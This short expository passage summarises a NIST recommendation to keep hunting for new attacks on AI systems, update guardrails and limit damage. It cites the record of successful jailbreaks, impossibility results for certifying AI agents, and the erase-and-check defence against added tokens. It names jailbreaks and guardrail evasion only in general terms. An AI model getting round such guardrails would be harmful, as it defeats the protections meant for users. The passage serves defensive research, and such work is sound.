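The NIST announcement recommends that developers constantly search for new attacks, update the guardrails against them, and limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding a new attack take more resources than attackers have. The long record of successful jailbreaks supports this advice even without the proof.

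*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) continues this kind of work, with a focus on AI agents. Impossibility results about all attacks do not rule out guarantees about some of them, such as erase-and-check's theorem on added tokens.
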